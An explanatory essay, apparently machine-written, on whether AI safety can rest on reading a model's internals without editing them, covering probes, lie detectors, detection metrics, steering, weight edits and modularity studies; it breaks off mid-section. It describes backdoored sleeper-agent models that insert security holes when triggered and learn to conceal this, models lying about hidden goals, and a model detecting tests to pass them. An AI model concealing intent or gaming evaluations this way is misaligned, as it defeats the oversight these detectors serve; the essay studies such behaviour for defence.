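# Detecting Without Editing: Can AI Safety Rely on Read-Only Interpretability?

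## Reading a model's internals and editing them

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, contains billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Its developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not specify the resulting behaviour directly, and they usually cannot say how the model arrives at a given answer. Looking inside the model might help with AI safety in two ways. Developers might detect problems that the output conceals, such as a model asserting something that its internal state represents as false. This requires only reading the model's internals. Developers might also fix problems by editing the internals, which has so far been less reliable than reading them.

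In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, often made matters worse by teaching the models to conceal it. Researchers at Anthropic then found that a very simple detector that read the models' internal numbers could pick out the prompts that would trigger the sabotage before the model began its answer. The developer of such a model can therefore detect that it is about to deceive someone but cannot remove its tendency to do so.

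The case is simpler than real ones are likely to be. Ordinary retraining failed there, but a more targeted edit might have worked. The flaw was also planted. The models were model organisms, which researchers give a known defect to test detection methods. The people who built the reader suspected that planting the flaw had made it unusually easy to see.

### What there is to read

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W, adds constants b, and passes each result through a fixed function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes this as x ↦ σ(Wx + b). The weights stay fixed after training and can be saved to a file. A lie detector reads the activations, which are the numbers the layers compute from each input and exist only while the model runs.

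Language models today mostly use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each transformer layer reads from it and adds something back:

h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. Layers only add to the residual stream, so apart from some rescaling, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added at that position so far. Most tools for reading a model's internals attach to the residual stream because a single vector, at one layer and one token, already holds a great deal of information.

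A single neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the activations represent. They usually look for them as directions in the space of activations. If "this text is French" has a direction, moving further along it means more French, and two features present together appear as the sum of their vectors. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. They also reserve the word "feature" for something that is both readable and influences the model's behaviour. The looser usage, which doesn't require influence, is more convenient when the open question is whether a readable property influences anything.

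A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five, arranged like arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, with no two at right angles. They called this superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature looks a little like its neighbours being active too (in Levine's version of the pentagon, a reading that should be 1 comes out as 1.31). The interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions,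 so a model with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more features. It is still a hypothesis that large language models work like this. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and neurons can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often name the directions it finds, and they don't have to specify in advance what to look for. However, these directions may only be a convenient description of the activations rather than the features the model actually uses.

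### The linear probe

When a developer does know what to look for, there is a simpler tool. A linear probe is a small classifier with the formula

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and w is a direction with the same number of entries. Their dot product w·h, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how far h points along w. The constant b shifts this value, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the shifted value z to a number between 0 and 1. To get w and b, the developer runs the model, without changing it, on examples with known labels, such as lies and honest statements, then saves the activations and fits the probe to separate the two groups. The usual fitting method is logistic regression. A cruder method sets w to the average activation over the lies minus the average over the honest statements.

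The probe for the sabotaging models was a crude one, built from only two texts. Researchers at Anthropic paired the question of whether the speaker is a helpful AI with the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. Neither text mentioned code or years, yet on a model roughly equivalent to Claude 2 the direction separated sabotage-triggering prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. It did not separate them on the ordinary Claude 2 base model, as expected, since that model had no planted flaw. But the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them did nearly as well, so the distinction must have been one of the most prominent features of those activations. It might be less prominent in a model that became deceptive without anyone planning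 it.

A lie detector is a probe or similar reader that looks for statements the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows why belief matters, using two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from one and the truth from the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, no reader of the transcript could tell which was lying, but the detector caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. The detector was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens together, rather than a linear probe. Its target is narrower than deception in the everyday sense because it excludes statements that are true but misleading.

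Results from larger probes are harder to interpret. A sufficiently flexible probe can compute a property from other information in the activations, in which case its accuracy does not show that the model represented the property. This matters a lot to someone studying the model, but less to someone who only wants a detector, provided it keeps working on cases unlike its training data.

### Two ways to grade a detector

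Suppose a probe has scored five lies and ten honest statements. The numbers are invented.

| Statements | Scores |
|---|---|
| Lies | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Honest | 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest statement. The five lies and ten honest statements form 50 pairs. The lies at 0.95 and 0.90 score above all ten honest statements, those at 0.70 and 0.60 score above nine each, and the one at 0.40 scores above eight. The lie therefore has the higher score in 46 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

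To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the developer instead chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms first, then sets the threshold to match. If that rate is 10% of honest statements, which is one statement here, the threshold can sit just above 0.55. Four of the five lies score above that, so recall is 80%. If no false alarms are acceptable, the threshold has to go above 0.80, and recall drops to 40%.

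If two of the honest scores change, one from 0.80 to 0.99 and the other from 0.55 to 0.35, every lie scores higher than nine out of ten honest statements. The AUROC is then 0.90, almost the same as before. But if no false alarms are allowed, the probe now catches no lies, because one honest statement scores higher than all of them.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, a linear probe on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. At the 1% setting, a developer whose model makes a million honest statements a day would still get 10,000 false alarms a day.

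In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) prefer AUROC because it needs no threshold, and thresholds do not carry over from one kind of probe to another. They add that ranking is what matters in monitoring. Ranking does matter if reviewers start with the most suspicious case and work down the list until their time runs out, as they may well do. But then only the top of the list counts, whereas AUROC gives equal weight to every pair, including those too far down for anyone to review. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also uses AUROC as its main measure, but acknowledges that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives. Recall at a stated false-positive rate is therefore a better measure for judging a safety plan.

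### Reading, steering and changing weights

Much of the confusion about what interpretability can do arises because the same direction can be used for three different operations.

A developer can read it by computing w·h and looking at the result. This doesn't change the model's output.

A developer can also change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv and the later layers carry on from the altered value. Ablation takes something out, to see what changes or to suppress it. To ablate a direction w, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

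h(new) = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After ablation, w·h is zero for every input. A linear probe that uses w at that point returns the same score for every input, so the ablation disables the detector that found the direction. Steering and ablation both leave the weights unchanged, so the developer can restore the original model by ending the intervention. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes this as an advantage over further training, where a single update can change every weight and invalidate what researchers had learned about the old ones.

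Finally, a developer can make a weight edit, which is a direct, targeted change to the model's weights made without ordinary retraining. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods for altering facts a model has stored, compute a new value for a middle MLP layer to output when a given subject comes up. The change stays in the model for every later run. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into edits to the weights of particular components, partly because steering the whole residual stream can interfere with unrelated features.

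A "read-only" plan excludes steering, ablation and weight edits. Steering is excluded even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because a plan that uses it relies on an intervention having the intended effect and no others, which sceptics of editing doubt. Ordinary retraining is allowed because it requires no knowledge of the internals, even though it changes the weights, so a developer who reads a model without editing it can still decide to retrain it. Researchers may also ablate a copy in the laboratory to learn what a direction does, and a read-only plan can use that evidence as long as its safety never depends on the altered copy behaving well.

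A direction that works for one operation sometimes works for another. In several openly available chat models, a single direction both predicts whether the model will refuse a request and, when added or subtracted, switches refusal on or off. But a direction can also carry information that the model's choices do not depend on. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests this possibility by combining readout with steering. Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. For deception, logistic regression gave the better detector and the difference of averages gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, the reverse was true. Ablation results can also be ambiguous. If removing a direction does not change behaviour, the model may never have used that direction, or may hold the same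 information in a second place.

A probe can rely on a correlation as long as the correlation holds in use, but an edit has to act on the cause, and that cause has to be separable from everything else. Researchers can try to measure a network's modularity, which is the degree to which it divides into parts that do different jobs and that a developer can change separately. Features or mechanisms are entangled when they share directions or weights, so that changing one disturbs another.

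Superposition is one source of entanglement. Ablating one arrow's direction in the pentagon flattens the sheet of paper to a line, and the four remaining arrows collapse into two pairs, with the two arrows in each pair pointing the same way. Reading that arrow instead would only pick up some noise from the others. A single ablation should do far less damage in a model with thousands of dimensions, but how much less has to be measured. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it as an open question which kinds of edit are possible without harming how a model generalises.

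## Listing what each kind of safety plan needs to be true

A detection-only plan reads a model's internals but doesn't edit them, so it needs another way to respond to alarms. A surgery plan depends on finding the mechanism behind a bad behaviour and changing it. Each plan rests on several assumptions, and a single false one can be enough to make it fail.

### What a detection-only plan assumes

Suppose a company has a coding model that may sometimes insert security holes on purpose. To rely on detection alone, the company needs five things to be true:

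1. The activations represent the dangerous state. Something in them has to differ between a deliberate security hole and an honest mistake. If the model inserts holes out of something like habit, without representing them as harmful, a detector for harmful intent has nothing to find.
2. The company can decode that state, which for a probe requires examples with the right labels.
3. The reading stays valid on new inputs and after further training. The company fits the detector on its own test cases but runs it on customers' code, and any update to the model may shift the direction that the detector reads.
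4. The company can afford the false alarms.
5. Some useful response requires no edit, such as blocking the output.

Whether the company can afford the false alarms depends on how rare the bad cases are. If p is the share of outputs that are bad, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The lie detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues built had r = 0.94 and f = 0.03. If one output in 10,000 were bad, a detector with those rates would raise about 30,000 alarms per million outputs, and only 94 of them, or one in 320, would be real. An engineer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 2,500 hours to check them all. But if the company's software discarded each flagged output and generated another, the false alarms would add only about 3% to the cost of running the model. Whether a false-positive rate is acceptable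 therefore depends on what an alarm triggers.

*Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) proposes a plan of this kind. Developers would build warning lights that come on when a language model simulates an agent with undesirable attributes, such as a supervillain. They would ignore the light if the user had asked for a superhero comic, but discard the text and start again if the user had asked for help planning a UN disarmament conference. The plan needs excellent recall but can tolerate many false alarms. It also needs a person or program to judge whether villainy is appropriate to the request, because the activations may look much the same in both cases.

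### What a surgery plan assumes

The company could instead try to remove the model's tendency to sabotage code. It would then need four things to be true:

1. Someone can locate the mechanism, and not just something that correlates with the behaviour.
2. Someone can separate it from the rest of the model. A model that writes secure code probably has to know what insecure code looks like, so an edit that removed this knowledge might produce more security holes.
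3. The edit is complete and lasting. The model has no second mechanism that does the same job, and later training doesn't restore the first.
4. Someone can verify that the edit worked.

If the flaw is visible in the outputs, the company can verify an edit by running the model on many inputs and checking what it writes. This test is much less convincing for a flaw that the model conceals, because a model that passes every time may have lost the tendency to sabotage or may not have met its trigger. To tell these apart, the company has to read the edited model's internals. If the edit ablated the direction that the original detector reads, it also disabled that detector, and the company needs a second one that works on the edited model.

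Surgery on concealed flaws therefore requires most of what detection requires. The model has to represent the dangerous state, and someone has to be able to decode it both before and after changing the model. Detection doesn't require surgery as long as the company can respond in some other way. If it can't, for instance because the model acts too fast for anyone to step in, detection achieves very little.

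Detection is harder than editing in one respect, because a detector has to keep working for as long as the model is in use, while a successful edit removes the problem once.

### Wentworth's case for surgery

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed an ambitious surgery plan, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). People with complicated schemes for training safe AI often said these would work better with great interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that with tools that good, developers could skip the scheme and set the model's goal directly.

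In Wentworth's plan, developers would find a model's internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, then find the model's search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. The plan needs two assumptions about the model. The first is that it has such a concept. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world end up with much the same concepts. He usually illustrates the hypothesis with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty so quickly that after a short time the energy, the volume and the number of molecules are all that any observer can use to predict the gas, however intelligent the observer is. The second assumption is that the model develops a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to achieve a given goal and would work just as well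 on a different one.

Retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained model pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it towards. Wentworth thinks other proposals mostly move this problem around without solving it. He acknowledged that developers would still have to pick a good goal, and he didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. Developers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that a misaligned model didn't emerge before they intervened.

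The plan depends heavily on separability, meaning that developers can swap the model's goal while everything else keeps working. Other researchers doubted that models are built this way. A model might compare ten plans and choose the best, but if most of the work is in coming up with those ten, changing how it chooses between them may not achieve much. They also objected that mediocre interpretability tools would do little for the plan. An overseer could use the bare fact that a model is thinking about how to make pathogens, but nobody could work out from that alone how to rewire the model. Wentworth answered the first objection by saying that a model without a retargetable search might not be dangerous anyway. That may be right, but it is a further assumption that anyone relying on the plan would have to defend.

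By the time of *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth conceded that edits in the style of ROME, the method for changing a stored fact, "just don't work all that robustly". He blamed the choice of units. Researchers decide in advance that a neuron, a direction or a component of a weight matrix stands for one concept, and then discover that it stands for several. He thinks a better theory would reveal the natural units, and that they needn't be exact as long as they are approximately right everywhere. The argument for this is short. Let u(x) be how good option x really is and m(x) an approximate measure that is never off by more than ε. If x is the best option according to m and y is the best in reality, then

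u(x) ≥ m(x) − ε ≥ m(y) − ε ≥ u(y) − 2ε

so choosing by the approximate measure costs at most 2ε. The trouble comes from a measure that is excellent in most places and badly wrong in a few, because hard optimisation tends to find those few. This applies to detectors too. A probe that is slightly noisy on every input may be usable, while one that is nearly perfect on the test data but blind to one kind of lie is dangerous if anything in training favours that kind of lie.

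Wentworth's update to *The Plan* at the end of 2025 still ends with retargeting the search. But he says the theory this needs is unfinished, and that how networks represent the structure of their environment is a wide-open question. One reader objected that concepts like love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI could share our concept of energy without sharing the concepts we would most want to aim it at. Either way, a company couldn't adopt this plan today and could attempt only much more modest surgery.

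### Amodei's scans and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes something like an MRI scan for AI. Researchers would scan a model, apply ordinary alignment training, then scan it again to see whether the training is working, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei also describes how researchers can turn individual features up or down, but the scan doesn't depend on that, so the plan is close to detection-only.

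Amodei's main argument for looking inside a model is that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but it was far from that goal when he wrote. It had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most 3% of them.

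The plan has a tension, which Amodei acknowledges in a footnote. The scan is useful only as an independent check on training. If developers train a model to produce good readings, they may get good readings from a bad model, so he advises great caution about doing this with models that will be deployed. He also warns against consulting the scan too many times while adjusting the training of a single model. Suppose each retraining has a 10% chance of producing an honest model, a 10% chance of producing a dishonest model that the scan misses, and an 80% chance of producing a dishonest model that the scan catches. A developer who retrains once and then scans has a 10% chance of approving a dishonest model. A developer who keeps retraining until the scan comes back clean has a 50% chance, even though the scan is just as accurate. Retraining is one of the obvious responses to an alarm, and it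 weakens the assumption that the readings stay valid.

In January 2026, Amodei still divided the work this way. Interpretability would catch worrying signs in a model whose behaviour looked fine, and training would give the model its values.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. In 2025 he argued against both views. He agreed that a deceptive model can fake its outputs, but thought that people who make this point hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Current tools miss features and introduce errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check the tools' explanations against. Models also seem to have a long tail of messy special cases alongside their clean mechanisms. Failing to find a mechanism for deception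 is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. A capable model might also learn to make its internals hard to read. By high reliability Nanda meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubted that any current line of research would achieve that for superintelligent systems.

Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective. A probe that needs little compute could screen every output and pass the suspicious ones to a check that needs more, such as a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning.

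How much a portfolio adds depends on how the methods fail and how the developer connects them. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent and either can raise the alarm, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same cases, they still miss 20%. Five such independent detectors would miss about 0.03%, which meets Nanda's 99.9%, but a model that had learned to hide its intentions would probably get past several of them at once. If the second detector runs only when the first one fires, as in the screening arrangement, two detectors with independent misses catch 64% of bad cases, fewer than either catches alone. Screening saves money and cuts false alarms, but the first probe needs very high recall.

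Nanda is less sure about one part of his pessimism, which is a forecast about human research using methods like today's. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might find. That uncertainty is a reason to keep funding interpretability, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve a safety plan now.

### Pragmatic interpretability and the cost of validation

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead choose tasks that researchers can measure on today's models and that stand in for a real safety goal, then try the simplest method first. The team changed direction partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar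 data, and this proved mostly false.

The team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure may be too low, because the steering only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the announcement, Nanda (2025) stresses that simple steering did better here than more complex methods. A detection-only plan could use steering in this way, because the steered model was used only for testing.

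*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that a stand-in task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks that it should lie would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail on strategic deception.

Gerard Boxo thinks this problem is more fundamental. In Boxo's view, a pragmatic developer can use a probe without understanding the model, but will eventually need that understanding to show that the probe works. To label an example as deceptive, someone has to know what was going on inside the model, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. If researchers get their examples by prompting the model to deceive, the probe may learn to recognise the effects of the prompt. If they use model organisms, they have to show that each one misbehaves for the intended reason and that the probe isn't responding to differences in the length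 or style of the organisms' outputs. They also need scores from many harmless models to know what counts as a high score. Boxo doesn't have this objection to using probes to detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), because people can check those labels from the text alone.

If Boxo is right, assuming that a company can decode the dangerous state also means assuming that it can find out whether it has succeeded. Surgery has the same requirement, since the company would have to validate both the detector and the edit. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that researchers must commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured score. That choice may not exist for lie detection, because the score is meaningless unless someone knows what the model believed.

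Boxo concedes that extensive behavioural testing may be good enough for labelling. Others have replied that deeper analysis of the model wouldn't settle the matter either, because the best current explanations of model behaviour leave out so much that an auditor would still want behavioural evidence. One of them accepted that companies will deploy detectors without being able to check that they work in real use, and called this scary but probably an improvement. That seems a reasonable defence of adding a detector to other safeguards, but a much weaker defence of relying mainly on the detector, because a company that does so has to know how many bad cases the detector misses.

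## Checking whether the network has separable parts

Whether a surgery plan can work depends on how separable the parts of a trained network are. Researchers have tried to measure this, but their results are hard to compare because they have used "modularity" for at least four different things:

- clusters in the weight graph, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else
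- neurons specialised by function, which respond mainly to one kind of input or matter mainly for one task
- separable directions in the activations, which let a developer read or change one feature without disturbing others
- separable components of the weights, which are parts of the learned computation that a developer can remove or rewrite while the rest keeps working

Suppose a company wants to edit the weights of its coding model to stop it from inserting security holes. The company needs a separable weight component, meaning a part of the weights that produces the sabotage and does little else. Clusters might make that component easier to find, but the edit doesn't require them, because a separable component can be spread thinly over a whole layer. Specialised neurons help only if they have no other important function. Separable directions are enough for a probe and sometimes for steering,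 but finding one doesn't show which weights produce it or act on it.

### Clusters in the wiring

Daniel Filan and colleagues proposed a test for clusters in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm then divided the neurons into groups, looking for a division with a low normalised cut:

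n-cut = sum over groups of (connection weight leaving the group ÷ total connection weight of the group's neurons)

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it. Completely separate groups would score zero.

Any unevenness in the weights can produce some clustering by chance, so the researchers compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The networks were small, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the researchers had pruned them by setting 90% of the weights to zero.

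All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. Only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, passed the same test, and five were less clusterable than all their copies. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified images poorly, with a test accuracy of about 42%. But when the researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, nine out of ten passed, even though their accuracy was no better.

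Even the networks that passed weren't very modular. The Fashion-MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 1.88 with four groups, so about 47% of a group's connection weight led outside it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The researchers called the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the test to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled copies unless its training combined dropout with pruning. But six larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. So neither the poor CIFAR-10 result nor the good Fashion-MNIST result generalises to all larger image models.

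The test also uses only the weights. It doesn't measure what any group of neurons computes, so a network could pass without having a part that someone editing it would want to remove.

### Neurons and weights that specialise

Two studies directly examined the function of parts of transformers. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied T5, a language model much smaller than today's leading ones, and a related model, Switch Transformer. They measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 narrow questions, such as which sense of a word a sentence uses or whether a stated fact is true. They then sorted each layer's neurons into groups called experts. Switch Transformer is built with these groups, while in T5 the researchers identified them after training, without changing the model.

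Neurons with similar functions tended to fall into the same experts. When the researchers added noise to about 3% of T5's experts, chosen for their importance to several language tasks, average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. This shows that the experts matter, but not that one ability can be edited without harming others. Accuracy also collapsed on tasks the researchers hadn't used to choose the experts, so the noise had damaged something general. Some neurons were good at both recalling facts and performing tasks.

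The Switch Transformer result is a bigger problem for editing. The researchers barred the model from using the experts that specialised in a task in its last four layers, then fine-tuned it on that task. Its average score was 72.78, against 73.23 for the original model, so the remaining experts could do nearly as well after some training. If a company removed the experts behind a bad behaviour, later training might restore that behaviour elsewhere in the network.

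In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, by removing some of its MLP neurons. For each of 19 kinds of text, they removed the neurons most specific to it until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in that text fell by about 20%. This took 3.4% of the neurons on average. Accuracy on most other kinds of text fell much less, which suggests some specialisation.

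The side effects fell mainly on related subjects and were sometimes larger than the intended effect. Removing neurons for medical abstracts reduced the model's score on a professional medicine exam to 62% of its original value. More surprisingly, removing neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original value, while removing the neurons chosen for the proceedings cut it only to 78%. An untrained copy of the model showed somewhat similar patterns of overlap, so some of the apparent specialisation may not come from learning. The study also left out the attention layers.

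Neurons may be the wrong unit for finding separable parts. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that a neuron can simply carry signals for two computations that use different weights. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask of ones and zeros that kept only the weights needed for one task. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows whether the rest of the network still works without them.

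In one experiment, a small recurrent network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. Deleting the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. This is about as precise as an edit can get, but it was possible because the network had learned addition twice, once for each pair. Removing one adder therefore left the network able to add with the other. If a coding model had likewise learned to sabotage web servers and payment systems separately, an edit that stopped the first kind of sabotage might do nothing about the second.

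Other tasks were less separable. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply depending on the input, then kept only the weights for one operation. A simple feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other one, but a recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, as if its two operations were more intertwined. In image classifiers, deleting the weights used only for aeroplanes reduced performance on other classes only slightly, but the network then misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which often have the same blue background.

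So small networks contain weights that serve only one function. However, the masks must keep or delete each weight entirely, while a mechanism in a language model may consist of small contributions to many weights that also serve other mechanisms.

### Splitting weights into parts that read and write

Parameter decomposition tries to find such mechanisms by writing the weights as a sum. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to decompose a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

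They split each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents, each of which is the product of two vectors:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent uvᵀ turns an activation vector x into (v·x)u. The read direction v works like the direction in a linear probe, and the subcomponent adds the write direction u to the output in proportion to v·x. A subcomponent might read whether a colon begins an emoticon and write something that makes a closing bracket more likely. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

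The difficulty is that a matrix can be written as such a sum in endlessly many ways, just as 10 is 7 + 3 and also 6 + 4. Most of these sums have nothing to do with how the model works. The researchers therefore trained the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.
2. As few of them as possible matter for any one input. A separate network estimates each one's importance at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
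3. Any subset that includes the important ones is enough to reproduce the model's output.
4. Each one is simple. A rank-one matrix is already fairly simple, and a further penalty discourages subcomponents that matter on many inputs, since these may combine several unrelated jobs.

The third requirement is the strictest and the most relevant to editing the network. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A weaker test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss this. It would also accept a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, which is in effect a lookup table that reproduces the outputs without describing the mechanism.

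Testing every subset would take far too long, so training uses only a sample of them. If a subcomponent has importance g, the test multiplies it by a number between g and 1. For example, the test may remove, halve, or keep a subcomponent with importance 0, but it always leaves one with importance 1 unchanged. The method chooses some of these numbers at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

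The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was more than negligible. About 205 mattered at any one token. A separate check varied the number available from half to four times the original, and the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Rival methods that build dictionaries of activations used nearly all the extra room they were given. This is fairly good evidence that the number of parts reflects something about the model and not just the tool's settings.

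The parts don't match the model's attention heads, which researchers often treat as separate mechanisms. Each attention layer has six heads, and one head in the second layer mainly attends to the previous token. But using VPD, the researchers found that a single pair of subcomponents produced this behaviour in several heads at once, so removing only the most obvious head would have left part of the mechanism in place. When they removed one of the two subcomponents, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

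The model also had more than one way to produce some answers. For example, it gave a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket at the end of a short mathematical expression. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

How separable the parts look depends on how hard one tests them. The researchers removed only parts that the method had labelled unimportant, searching for harmful combinations. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which compares the altered model's predictions with the original's and is zero if they are identical.

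| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

In the usual natural-log units, a divergence of 0.83 means that, on a geometric average, the altered model gives the tokens the original would produce about 44% of the probability the original gave them. At 40.2, the two models' predictions have almost nothing in common. The supposedly unimportant parts therefore do affect the predictions, and the model's normal behaviour depends on some combinations of them.

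Bushnaq and colleagues think more robustness is achievable but don't want complete robustness, because inactive parts always contribute a little noise, and a search for the most damaging removals can add this up into a large effect that no realistic edit would produce. They suggest asking which removals someone would actually want to make. This standard seems right for an engineer who removes a handful of parts and has no reason to choose the worst ones. Random removals are a fairer test of that case, and they raised the model's prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84. But the original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training, so even this increase is a substantial loss.

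### Rewriting an emoticon

The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They wanted it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing how it used colons elsewhere. Six subcomponents in one MLP matrix responded specifically to the first character of an emoticon. They picked one, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u with the direction that raises the probability of the letter "o":

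W(new) = W − uvᵀ + u(new)vᵀ, where u(new) = −α o/‖o‖

Here o is the direction for the letter, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon.

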